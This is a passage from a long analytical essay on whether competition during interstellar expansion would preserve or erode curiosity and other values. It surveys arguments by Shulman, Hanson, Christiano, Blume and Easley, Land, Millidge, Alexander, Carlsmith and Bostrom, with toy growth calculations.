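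Research before launch can similarly be worthwhile. A probe travelling a billion light years at close to light speed will arrive sooner if a one-year delay for research raises its speed by more than a billionth of light speed. Instrumental exploration could therefore be very valuable before departure, until little was left to discover that would make probes faster.

Interstellar gas also limits how fast probes can travel, because at high speed it acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that it would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a narrow rod could go somewhat faster. Once both sides reach the limit, more energy no longer adds useful speed. They can still send more probes, or riskier ones, in the hope that one gets there first. Sandberg compares such probes to lottery tickets and notes that sending them could in principle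 use up any amount of resources.

A simple contest shows how many resources that could use up. Suppose two agents each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one, which they divide in proportion to what each spends. If each wants to end up with as much as possible, both spend half of what they own. They split the new galaxy evenly, which they could have agreed to do without spending anything, and together they use up half a galaxy's worth of resources. This result assumes that extra spending always wins a larger share and that the agents can turn a star's resources into probes quickly, though most of a star's light will shine long after a short race is over.

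Neither of Hanson's works estimates what fraction of all resources the race would consume. Sandberg concludes that his analysis does not support the view that settlement would waste a significant amount, because the resources needed for speed are tiny compared with the space that fast probes can reach. He adds that conflicts or incentives to use resources early could still cause massive losses. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the scale of the waste "pretty unclear", because nobody knows how quickly colonists could harvest most of a star's energy. It warns that the race could, in the worst case, destroy much of the value of the future and favour "locusts", Shulman's label for agents that only want to expand as fast as possible.

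Locusts could also win a race that wasted very little. If hops are short and there are many generations, they take the frontier because they arrive first, even if they leave nearly every star behind them intact.

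## The reply that patient agents can keep their curiosity

Wanting something besides expansion does not in itself slow a probe down, so locusts need not arrive first. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents with other goals could expand as fast as locusts and pursue those goals once the race was over. A surveyor following this strategy would put off its studies until rivals could no longer gain anything by getting ahead of it.

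### Race first, study later

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilizations that begin to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, no one could do much about it. But if the two sides split the universe without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

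Eudaimonian probes are handicapped only by what they must carry that Locust probes do not. Any self-copying probe needs an AI to run it, maps of the sky and extensive technical knowledge, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to do something worthwhile later might add one part in a billion to this store. It could spell out what to do, or just tell the probe to obey orders sent behind the frontier. Engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the memory, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, a Eudaimonian probe would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and arrive less than four days late. A meteorite strike or an unlucky gap between stars would matter more than this delay.

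In an endless universe, a civilization whose probes were even a trillionth slower than its rival's would eventually fall behind. If the two start ten light years apart, the slower one is ten light years closer to everything on its own side, but its probes lose that lead after ten trillion light years. Beyond that distance, the faster probes arrive first everywhere. Shulman replies that no probe can travel that far, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies recede too fast to catch. Only galaxies within a few billion light years are potentially reachable. A surveyor whose probes were 1% slower would still be overtaken, because it would lose the same lead after 1,000 light years.

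The instruction also has to survive copying during the journey. Shulman, like Bostrom, expects error-correcting codes to prevent nearly all copying mistakes. A mutant probe that lost the instruction would be only a trillionth faster, so its descendants would hardly spread before the race ended.

The Eudaimonians would also have to compete with the locusts behind the frontier. Locust machines left there might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with one chance in ten trillion of catching the leaders, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes that helped the leaders go slightly faster. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do some of this too, because early gains in speed determine who gets many later colonies. As the reachable universe fills up, the same gains affect fewer and fewer colonies. An agent that wants to use the last galaxies has no reason to burn them for speed,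 and it could start conserving resources well before it reached them.

Hanson agreed in the comments that agents with a large share of the initial frontier can end up with a large share of whatever the race leaves unburnt. But he said they must compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis only once it is too far behind the frontier to help in the race. He thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

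Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that people who look further ahead face more competitive pressure. People who care only about the next 24 hours can spend them making art and falling in love, without even needing to eat, but people who care about the next decade have to work. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last the year but is less likely to last for decades. Hanson expects our descendants to take much longer views than we do, and so to pay more attention to competition. A surveyor that takes a long view can keep its goal, but it has less freedom to act on it in the meantime.

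### Copying the winner

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a more general idea of this kind. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from people's) might do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owner can use it for any goal, as with money, energy or territory. Christiano offers the assumption as a premise for other arguments and does not claim to have proved it.

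The name comes from a proof about two-player games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if going second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof relies on both players having the same moves and the same goal.

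A surveyor and a maker of paperclips both want resources first and can gather them in the same way until the end, when one builds telescopes and the other builds paperclips. But the surveyor's goal is harder to postpone. Paperclips can come from any suitable metal, whereas an agent that wants to know how life began on a particular planet cannot learn it after burning the planet for fuel. It could make a quick record first, but locusts would not use any resources on records. The researcher Wei Dai raised the general problem in reply to Christiano: an agent can win its share of influence and still not get what it wants, for example if it needs to act quickly.

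Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy they did not understand. He argued that an AI assistant that always deferred to its owner's short-term wishes would repeat the owner's mistakes, which a rival could exploit. Christiano replied that he had in mind a wish more like asking the assistant to make money and keep the owner in control of it, and that the assistant could work out how to do this.

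Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about people who care less than others about the distant future. Christiano granted that such people would end up with a smaller share of it but considered this a one-time loss. Wei Dai replied that one such loss could still destroy much of the future's potential value. A surveyor suffers this kind of loss if it spends half its resources on questions it wants answered now and uses the rest to compete with the expander. It starts the race at half the expander's size and stays at half if it spends nothing more on study.

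### A hundred and ten doublings

A surveyor that goes on studying while it grows loses ground with every doubling. As an illustration, suppose its curiosity lowers its growth rate by a fraction $c$. By the time the expander has doubled $n$ times, the surveyor has doubled only $(1-c)n$ times, so if they started equal, its relative size is

$$\frac{\text{surveyor}}{\text{expander}} = 2^{-cn}$$

Power use gives a rough value for $n$. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, which is 44 doublings. A galaxy like ours gives off about as much light as 30 billion suns, which adds 35. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach about four billion galaxies, which adds 32. The total is about 111, and somewhat larger estimates of the number of stars or galaxies bring it closer to 115. The table uses 113.

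| Cut in growth rate | Relative size after 44 doublings (the Sun's whole output) | Relative size after 113 doublings (a few billion galaxies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 92% |
| 1% | 74% | 46% |
| 5% | 22% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.04%, or about 1/2,500 |

The percentages in the first column are shares of the growth rate, not of resources. The surveyor in the opening example spent 5% of its resources on study, which cut its growth rate by 7.4%. After 113 rounds of copying, it would be about 1/330 the size of the expander.

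The last column assumes exponential growth throughout, which the speed of light rules out. Inside one solar system, machines can double in number as fast as they can build, but after that they have to wait for probes to reach other systems. A surveyor can study during the wait without falling behind if its probes leave on time and fly as fast as the expander's.

The 44-doubling column is therefore a better guide if a civilization launches most of its probes from one place. If it spreads from star to star, each new colony has to grow again before it can launch anything, and a surveyor that studies while it grows falls further behind each time. The result is then closer to the last column, or beyond it.

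Selection can also continue after growth stops, if rivals seize the surveyor's holdings or the surveyor replaces its own curious agents. If rivals captured 1% of its remaining star systems every million years, it would have 0.7% of them left after 500 million years. It would lose its curiosity just as fast if it replaced 1% of its remaining curious agents every million years with more efficient models that lacked the trait. The dimmest stars burn for trillions of years, so even a very slow loss over that time could reduce curiosity more than selection during the whole period of growth.

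### What markets reward

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a version of this contest without theft, asking whether trade moves wealth towards people with particular traits. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they prove that only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives when markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A trader with a factor of 0.99 values consumption in the next period at 99% of the same consumption now.

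Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work through a simple case. In each period the world falls into one of several states, and state $k$ has a true probability $p_k$. Trader $i$ believes that the probability is $q_{ik}$ and has a discount factor $\beta_i$. The trader's survival index is

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_{ik}}$$

The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes next to nothing. For instance, believing a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time lowers a trader's index by about 0.02, as much as having a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.99. In the paper's leading example, such a trader's wealth would halve about every 34 periods relative to that of an equally patient trader with correct beliefs.

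The index leaves out the trader's payoff function, which gives the satisfaction from each amount of consumption. The model also has only one consumption good. If one trader turned that good into planetary surveys and another turned it into paperclips, the model would treat them alike. As in Shulman's argument, an agent's survival would depend on how much it saved and how well it predicted, not on what it finally did with the proceeds.

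But the surveyor has to save as much as its rivals. In the leading example, traders with a discount factor of 0.99 consume 1% of their wealth each period. A locust that consumed nothing would need a factor of exactly 1, which the model rules out. The closer it came to that limit, the faster it would gain on anyone who consumed more. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) describes a related result about firms by the economists Dutta and Radner. Firms that try to maximize the dividends they can expect to pay their owners, discounted over time, almost surely fail in the end, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever. A surveyor that wants to enjoy its wealth faces the same conflict between serving its owner best and lasting longest.

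The theorem also depends on conditions that a colonization race would probably break. Blume and Easley find that payoff functions can matter for survival when markets are incomplete. Markets in such a race would probably be incomplete, because agents many light years apart could hardly insure each other against every possible disaster, and nobody could sell a claim on an unowned star. *The Market Organism* adds that its results may fail if the total amount of goods grows too quickly.

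Later research bears out this warning. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) reports a 2008 result by the economist Yan that attitudes to risk affect survival once the economy is growing. Majumdar also models two investors who have the same tastes and patience, one of whom makes forecasting errors that change over time. That investor's share of consumption shrinks to zero if the squares of the errors add up without limit, but not otherwise. Overestimates therefore do not cancel underestimates, but an investor whose error halves every year survives, because the squares add up to only a third more than the first one. A surveyor could make serious mistakes early on and still keep a share, as long as it corrected them fast enough.

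All this supports Shulman's argument fairly well for a settled economy with enforceable contracts, but much less well for a race to claim new stars.

### Bostrom's doubts about markets

People who value eudaemonic agents could spend their own money to keep them. Bostrom gives three reasons a free market might still fail to protect such agents, and each applies to a patient surveyor.

One problem with this reply is that property rights may be imperfect. Powerful rivals could rob eudaemonic agents in a coup or a series of small raids, or more subtly by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they stole because they would be less productive. Even perfect enforcement would not protect resources in space that nobody owned yet.

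Another is value drift, an unintended change in the goals of an agent or its copies. Even if curious and incurious agents grow at the same rate, curiosity declines when more agents lose it than gain it. If 1% of curious agents lose the trait in every generation and 0.1% of the rest gain it, the curious share settles at about 9%. Learning and new abilities can change an agent even when copying is perfect, so Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" in which an agent lets others it trusts reverse any change it would not have approved beforehand. A surveyor could give this power to an earlier copy of itself, which would check after each upgrade that the new version still wanted to survey.

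The remaining doubt is that a thriving eudaemonic population may be a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose a million agents all want curiosity to exist in the distant future, and each unit of money given to a conservation fund is worth a hundredth of a unit to every one of them. A gift of one unit then creates 10,000 units of benefit but returns only a hundredth of a unit to the giver. So each agent keeps its money, and curiosity disappears although they all wanted it to last. This is more of a problem for agents that admire curiosity than for those that have it, because a surveyor that wants to learn things itself gets the full benefit of its own studies.

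### Rivals who want the race

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the subject in a July 2025 talk, where he separated two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is the kind of wasteful race that Alexander described, which all sides would gladly end. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such races, because better technology may make agreements easier to keep. The second is a contest with locusts, who would not agree to end the race because they want the race itself.

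He also thinks strategy-stealing may fail here. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maker wants to turn that galaxy into paperclips, and the surveyor wants to study it, so neither can copy the locust without destroying what it wants to use.

How much the surveyor loses depends on how many new galaxies it can reach by burning each one. If each gives access to only one more, the agent burns one galaxy after another and ends with a single galaxy, as many as it would have had if it had never left. If each gives access to three more, about two thirds of the galaxies are in the last layer, and an agent that stops burning there keeps them. Shulman's plan needs something like the second case, or a race in which moving fast uses up very little.

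Carlsmith lists other advantages that a rival might have. It might be willing to lie, steal, or use methods that cause suffering. It might not mind value drift, and so not need to use resources to prevent it. It might also act before it has thought things through, which could matter in a race to launch, because an agent that stops to ask what it really wants to know gives the others a head start.

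Carlsmith concedes that his choice of rival favours his argument. Out of all possible goals, he picks the one that does best against the surveyor's, and the real competitors might not have that goal. Shulman gives a reason to think they would not. Launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and it is hard to rally people behind machines that only make more of themselves. Probes that would later build something valuable, or send back knowledge, have more to offer their backers. Carlsmith answers that competition could work gradually, favouring agents that are a little more like pure locusts at each step. He concludes that the best futures would probably need enforced limits on such agents.

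### Keeping what one has reached

Even a surveyor that kept pace with the locusts would then have to defend its galaxies. Hanson's assumption that conquest would not be worthwhile is disputable. Carlsmith is not confident that war in space favours the defender, though he often meets people who are. If it favours the attacker, the surveyor faces an arms race against agents that enjoy building weapons.

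In the written discussion of the talk, one commenter put the chance that defence is easier at about 80%. The commenter reasoned that attacking across such distances takes a lot of time and resources, so whoever arrives first can protect a system with a small part of its resources unless the attacker sends far more. The same commenter raised the serious objection that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they could not dodge quickly enough. Defenders who had to build something else would give up a lot of efficiency for safety.

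The commenter guessed that leaving locusts completely unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value. The loss would be larger if locusts had reached many galaxies first, especially if defence is easy, because they could then defend those galaxies too.

Whether a defence works also depends on how much larger the attacker has become. Suppose an attacker must spend 1,000 times as much as the defender to overcome a defence. An attacker that wants a profit will leave a system alone if the surveyor has spent more than 0.1% of the system's value on defending it. Locusts that are willing to fight at a loss are harder to stop. If curiosity cut the surveyor's growth rate by 1%, the locusts would be about 2.2 times its size, according to the table, and the surveyor could withstand an attack using everything they own by spending 0.22% of its resources on defence. If the cut was 10%, the locusts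 would be 2,500 times its size, and the surveyor could not hold out even if it spent everything.

Some weapons would make defences pointless. One that the commenters discuss is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter who favoured defence thought it about 40% likely that an advanced civilization could trigger it. Nobody would gain resources by doing so, but an agent with very few resources could destroy everyone else's, and preventing it would require policing everywhere.

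Shulman thought the need for defence could at least interfere with very slow plans. An agent might want to save its energy for trillions of years, until the universe is colder and the same energy can run more computation. If it could not keep its energy that long, it could use it up quickly instead. A surveyor that did this would still get answers, but fewer than it had hoped for.

### Curiosity on hold

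A race to galaxies ten billion light years away would last at least ten billion years, more than twice the present age of the Earth. During that time, a patient surveyor's probes would explore only as much as exploring helped them expand, so an observer could hardly tell them from a locust's probes. The surveyor's terminal curiosity would still be one of its goals, but it would not yet affect what the surveyor did.

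The patient surveyor keeps its terminal curiosity, because it would start to study if the race ended tomorrow. Bostrom describes agents in a similar position who must suppress their inclinations forever, but the surveyor's race will end if the reachable universe is finite and the losers accept the result.

The answer is less favourable for appreciators. The race does not require anyone to enjoy anything, so there might be no appreciators for ten billion years, even if the probes had instructions to create some afterwards. Someone who cares about the total amount of appreciation can accept that delay, because ten billion years is only 1% of a trillion, but the plan offers nothing to someone who cares about the minds that live during the race. Some things worth studying would also be lost, since stars like the Sun burn out in about ten billion years and any living things around them would be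 gone by then.

The instruction might also fail when the time comes. Error-correcting codes can preserve its wording, but they cannot guarantee that an AI that has redesigned itself many times will still interpret it as its makers intended. Selection would not keep it working, because an unused instruction gives no advantage. Shulman's alternative, in which probes wait for orders from behind the frontier, works only if whoever sends the orders is still curious.

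The surveyor can still do some studying while it expands, though. If it had spent a billionth of its resources on curiosity in every round, it would be only about a ten-millionth smaller than the expander after 113 doublings. Once it controlled the Sun's whole output, that billionth would be about 19,000 times as much power as humanity uses today.

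## The view that competition would preserve or recreate curiosity

The only reason a patient surveyor has to put off its studies is that they would slow it down. Some writers think curiosity instead makes an agent faster, so competition would spread it. Others expect intelligent rivals to develop values like ours, or new minds to emerge from an economy that no longer contains any.

### Curiosity as an advantage

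The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on what he calls "artificial curiosity". In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he describes AIs that invent their own experiments and are rewarded for creating and solving problems they could not solve before, a bit like children at play. He expects many such AIs to improve themselves, build self-copying factories in the asteroid belt and fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. No single AI would rule the others, and they would have conflicting, fast-changing goals and live in "AI ecologies driven by intense competition and collaboration".

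Schmidhuber gives a reason to expect curious AIs to do well there. He says in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that AIs that cannot set their own goals "are not going to become as smart" as those that can. The opening example, in which the surveyor multiplies by 1.9 each round and the expander by 2, shows how this could matter. Suppose each round of study also makes all the surveyor's later building 1% more productive, and the expander never learns how. The surveyor then grows faster than the expander from the seventh round on, and owns more probes after twelve rounds.

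But an expander that could foresee these benefits would carry out the same studies. The surveyor's most dangerous rival is an agent that studies only what will be useful. Curiosity gives the surveyor an advantage over that rival only where it is hard to tell in advance which studies will be useful.

Schmidhuber himself has designed a theoretical rival of roughly this kind. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), he describes the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change serves its goal. If its goal were to expand, it would make itself more exploratory only after proving that this would help it expand. Proof is a demanding standard, so such a machine might miss discoveries that a curious one would make by chance. Schmidhuber says in the interview that physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals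 help AIs multiply, and that survivors will decide "in hindsight" which values were good, but he does not say that curious AIs must win.

Even if his curious AIs won, they might not stay interested in what they found. In the Scientific American essay, he predicts that life will interest some of them, but perhaps only until they understand it completely. An AI rewarded for solving new problems gets no reward from a planet it already understands. Its terminal curiosity would survive, but it might never revisit the planets it had catalogued just for pleasure.

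### The will to think

The philosopher Nick Land goes further and rejects the orthogonality thesis, which says that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AIs would seek things such as resources, efficiency and their own survival, because these help with most goals. Land thinks these drives are the only real goals, and that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a useful one. He describes intelligence as "indistinguishable from an effective will-to-think". He considers the drive to become more intelligent the most important drive, and he expects an AI that follows it to outcompete any AI with a different goal.

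In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the blogger Malcolm Pollack uses capitalism to explain the dispute. If accumulating resources becomes an end in itself and displaces other human values, people who accept orthogonality will say that a means has replaced an end, and will resist. Land denies that there was any higher end to displace.

The obvious reply to Land is that an agent with a fixed goal can also make itself more intelligent, as a means to that goal. Land answers with a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it. An agent that refuses such pills to protect its goal may fall behind one that takes them all. A critic objects that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would mean. But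 both options take time, which an agent in a race might not have.

The surveyor's interest in planets is one of the goals at risk. If it accepts 100 upgrades and each has a 1% chance of removing that interest, it has about a 37% chance of keeping it. The winners Land describes would value better thinking for its own sake, but they would study a planet only if doing so improved their thinking.

They might not win, either, because thinking uses resources. One critic argues that physics therefore selects against thinking for too long and against being unnecessarily intelligent. As an illustration, suppose an agent spends a share $s$ of its resources on improving its mind and the rest on building, and grows at a rate

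$$g \propto s^{0.2}\,(1-s)^{0.8}$$

An agent grows fastest when it spends 20% of its resources on thinking. One that loves thinking and spends half its resources on it grows only about 82% as fast. A locust would choose 20% without loving thought. Competition does reward intelligence, as Land argues, but only until more thinking no longer speeds growth.

### Values that competition has already produced

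Competition has already produced at least one curious species. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, takes this as a reason to doubt that harsh competition destroys all values. He starts with plankton. Many kinds coexist at the Malthusian limit in a largely uniform ocean, where one kind should have replaced the rest if competition always led to a single best design. No organism has enough energy to be good at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When a species becomes very common, its competitors also benefit more from specializing against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

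This kind of selection could protect the surveyor. Suppose specialists attack each design in proportion to how common it is, and would cut the growth of a design that made up the whole population by 10%. The surveyor's share of the probes then settles at about 26% instead of falling towards zero. But this protection comes from having a different design, so an expander that copied the surveyor's design without the useless studies would get the same protection and grow faster.

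Millidge notes that human drives all evolved under competition. He explains friendship and love as ways of getting help in times of trouble, and anger as a way of punishing cheats. He calls play and curiosity "very simple exploration drives" that push a learner to try unfamiliar things. He doubts that easier conditions would have produced anything better, since traits free to drift mostly get worse. Land makes a similar but harsher claim, that "everything of value has been built in Hell".

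Millidge does not expect such values to evolve everywhere. He lists the conditions they need:

- The agents have roughly equal power.
- They can gain by working together.
- They have to guard against cheating and deception.
- They remember how others have treated them.
- They can communicate well.
- They cannot calculate the best action in every case.

Most of these conditions concern cooperation, and an agent can be curious without partners. The limit on calculation matters most for curiosity, because it makes rules of thumb useful. Suppose one planet in ten has ore worth twenty probes, and surveying a planet uses the resources for one. An agent that surveys all ten gains ten probes. A rival that predicts perfectly where the ore is, and surveys only that planet, gains 14 if each prediction takes half a probe's worth of computing. If each prediction takes one and a half probes' worth, the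 rival gains only four, fewer than the agent that surveys every planet.

AIs might have enough computing power to do without such rules. Millidge accepts that they would then have no values in moral philosophers' sense of the word, only an "endless calculation" of when to cooperate and when to cheat.

A commenter on the talk argues that even a useful rule of thumb is not a value. A child who learns to ask its parents for lifts drops the habit almost immediately after growing up. Someone who puts on high heels quickly abandons a way of walking that has worked for decades. People change thousands of such habits without effort when circumstances change, but someone who cares about a friend for the friend's own sake does not stop caring when the friendship stops being useful. An agent that surveys every planet because looking takes fewer resources than predicting has only a habit, and will give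 it up once prediction takes few resources. The commenter, like Soares, concludes that a sufficiently strategic AI "doesn't need curiosity".

A lasting drive to explore would not have to resemble ours, either. Another commenter thinks several sets of drives could have evolved that made our ancestors reproduce, some as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. One kind of curiosity might respond to anything surprising, and another only to surprises about rivals. Both would help an agent compete, but the second would never lead it to stop at a planet without rivals.

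Carlsmith gives a further reason for caution in Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*. He imagines a line of fish in which each new kind is bigger and eats the kind that produced it. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced middle-sized fish and still want it to stop there. Competition produced human curiosity, but it could later produce something that replaces that curiosity. Millidge largely accepts this. He says only that competition can produce good things, as it did in human evolution, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans or rest on values we would admire.

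Cooperation could still help a surveyor if AIs could merge. Millidge suggests that minds which can read each other's thoughts might combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals. No AI would want to join a mind that ignored its values, so the merged mind's values would have to reflect those of its members. One commenter describes a merger in which a party with 1% of the bargaining power gets 1% of the weight in the new mind's goals.

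Under such a contract, 1% of the weight may not mean 1% of the resources. Suppose the other 99% of the weight goes to making paperclips. If the value of paperclips and of discoveries grows in proportion to spending on each, and a unit of resources achieves equally much of either, the merged mind will make only paperclips. If the value of each grows like the logarithm of spending, so that each further unit adds less, the mind will spend exactly 1% on discovery. The surveyor would be safer with a guaranteed share of the resources. It would also need the contract to last, and Millidge warns that parts of a merged mind might start copying themselves at the expense of the whole, like a cancer.

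### Minds that grow out of an economy

Competition might remove every conscious mind and later produce new ones. Scott Alexander calls this possibility "a very faint glimmer of hope" in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*. He warns at the start that the essay "fell into total crackpottery" and that he should have written its second half as a science fiction story.

He imagines an economy that has reached the physical limits of technology. Its agents are tiny and extremely fast, and they act almost entirely on reflex, because any that ignored the most profitable choice went extinct long ago. Someone who captured a metre-wide sphere of this economy might not realize that it contained agents, because it would look like a region of space with its own laws of physics.

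Ordinary physics allows some structures to copy themselves, as does Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Alexander suggests that self-copying patterns might also arise from the activity of a vast economy, much as business cycles arise in ours without anyone planning them. The patterns could then evolve as life on Earth did, become intelligent and study the economy they were made of, perhaps without ever finding out that it was an economy.

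Competition among the tiny agents would not remove these minds in the usual way. The surveyor loses ground because its studies use resources that could have gone into growth. These minds are patterns in the economy, and they take no resources from the agents that form them, since each agent still acts as profitably as it can at every moment.

For the same reason, the agents would do nothing to preserve the pattern. If they found slightly better reflexes, the laws the pattern depended on would change. So for minds to evolve, the economy would have to stop innovating and stay much the same for as long as evolution took. Even then, minds might not appear, just as nobody has found life on Mars although the laws of physics are the same there as on Earth.

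Alexander also considers whether the whole economy might come to resemble a single organism, as an ant colony does. It might sense threats and debate large decisions. He thinks that if the economy's parts controlled a central planner in detail, they would strip the planner of consciousness. A planner that emerged from a series of bargains might have "some wiggle room", which could leave space for thoughts with no economic purpose.

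New minds could also repeat the mistakes of the old ones. Alexander says they might fall into another Malthusian trap, create a singleton that only makes paperclips, or create a good singleton and go on studying the universe. Made-up numbers show how much repeated attempts would help. Suppose each set of minds has a 10% chance of a good outcome and a 50% chance of ending in an economy from which new minds grow. The chance that some set eventually succeeds is then

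$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.5} = 0.2$$

If new minds grow only 10% of the time, the total is 11%, hardly better than a single attempt.

Success would bring back exploration, curiosity valued for its own sake, and appreciators, but it would not continue any earlier agent's curiosity. A surveyor that wanted its own questions answered would gain nothing unless the new minds happened to ask the same questions.

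### Life among locusts

On the Forethought podcast, Carlsmith asks whether a world of locusts would be as bleak as people fear. He points out that real locusts are not very competitive, because they eat crops without planning for the next harvest, much as a cancer kills its host and dies with it. Agents that spread through the universe would need to understand it very well to build excellent spaceships. He expects a world with "godlike minds", though he says they might not be conscious. Their technology would probably be intricate, with factories making parts for other factories, but he doubts that this would be much comfort.

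A superintelligence could perhaps expand without leaving such minds everywhere. An audience member at one of Carlsmith's talks suggested that it might release a blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that a blight might not be enough if it met intelligent enemies or new problems. Simple replicators could therefore take over places without rivals, while scientists and engineers remained in contested places.

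Those scientists might never run out of work, because competitors have no single ranking. As Carlsmith puts it, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If every strategy loses to some other, the most successful one may keep changing, and agents will have to keep watching each other. But this does not guarantee endless discovery. Rock-paper-scissors players have to watch each other, yet they learn nothing new about the game. If technology reached its limits, as Alexander imagines, locusts might still gather huge amounts of information about their rivals' movements without looking for new laws of nature.

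An arms race in research could also produce great science without anyone valuing curiosity for its own sake. Two locust powers might each build a billion laboratories to find better engines and weapons. If one of them won, or research stopped improving the weapons, the laboratories would close.

The science might also have gaps. Carlsmith observes that good mathematics usually makes an agent more powerful, so competition tends to favour minds that get it right. But if being wrong about some area of mathematics were an advantage, enough selection could produce minds that were wrong about that area alone. He argues that the same could happen to moral motives, even in minds intelligent enough to know what is right. A locust might likewise understand why someone would want to know how life began on a planet, and still not stop to investigate.

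### Whether competition would keep consciousness

Whether anyone would enjoy the research is a separate question. Carlsmith illustrates the worry about consciousness with a company that gives its staff only as much holiday as they need to stay productive, then abolishes holidays once it can build workers that don't need them. Joy, love and consciousness could also be eliminated if agents worked just as well without them.

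But engineers may be unable to remove consciousness and leave the rest of a mind working. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any agent that models itself and the world, and can examine its own thoughts, is conscious to some degree. A locust would need all these abilities to plan, fight and redesign itself. If they were enough for consciousness, competition would preserve it.

In a thought experiment from the Forethought podcast, a person's brain turns out to be a computer made of gold, and engineers gradually replace its parts with silver ones that run the same algorithm. The person behaves as before and still reports being conscious. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that the silver brain is conscious, because the way the person checks for consciousness never depended on gold. If he is right, competition could switch minds to cheaper materials without making them any less conscious.

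Competition could also change the algorithm, which the thought experiment keeps fixed. A company that wanted better surveys would have no reason to keep an algorithm copied from a human brain if another used half the energy. Carlsmith thinks consciousness is probably possible in systems that work very differently from ours, but the most efficient surveyor might still not be conscious.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He doubts that well-designed things are always beautiful, as some people hope, because he does not find missiles especially beautiful, though a gazelle is. He also mentions that pleasure may come with getting what one wants. A locust that felt such pleasure might delight in a planet full of fuel and feel nothing about one that held only the ruins of an extinct civilization.

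## The view that competition itself must be limited

Patience or usefulness might preserve some curiosity, but a surveyor that relies on either has little control over the outcome. Bostrom argues that if free competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents, people who want to keep them have to change the competition. He rejects the argument that competition should be left alone because the fitter agents deserve to win. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than its victims, he says, but its victory would not be good. He also rejects the argument that nobody can resist evolution. Evolution made people what they are, but he sees no principle that stops them from learning to steer it.

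### Two remedies

Bostrom thinks a civilization has only two possible remedies. It could prevent agents that care only about fitness from arising, or it could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic traits become the fittest.

Preventing agents from changing would take much more than eliminating copying errors, because agents also change as they learn, upgrade themselves and share modules. Bostrom suspects it would take a completely static society that banned individual experiments and enhancement and allowed no social reorganization. He finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. In such a world, the surveyor would lose much of what it wanted to protect.

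Even a static society would fail if some of its founders were already expanders. Bostrom is sure that some people alive today would, as uploads, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as a complete solution. He would still use it against specific dangers, such as by outlawing powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

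The other remedy works because fitness depends on laws and institutions as well as on nature. Bostrom denies that this amounts to helping the weak, since a society's rules partly determine who is strong. A ban on outsourcing would be wasteful, because outsourcing is the best way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most productive. Many agents that care only about fitness could stay, and some would be very useful. The dangerous ones are those that shrink the space in which eudaemonic agents can live.

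In the opening example, the tax could be small. Suppose the expander and the surveyor own equal numbers of probes, and a government taxes the expander's resources each round and gives the money to the surveyor. The surveyor still spends 5% of everything it has on study. A tax of about 2.6% makes both multiply by 1.95 each round. If the surveyor owns only a tenth of the probes, a tax of about 0.5% is enough, because the money is split among fewer probes.

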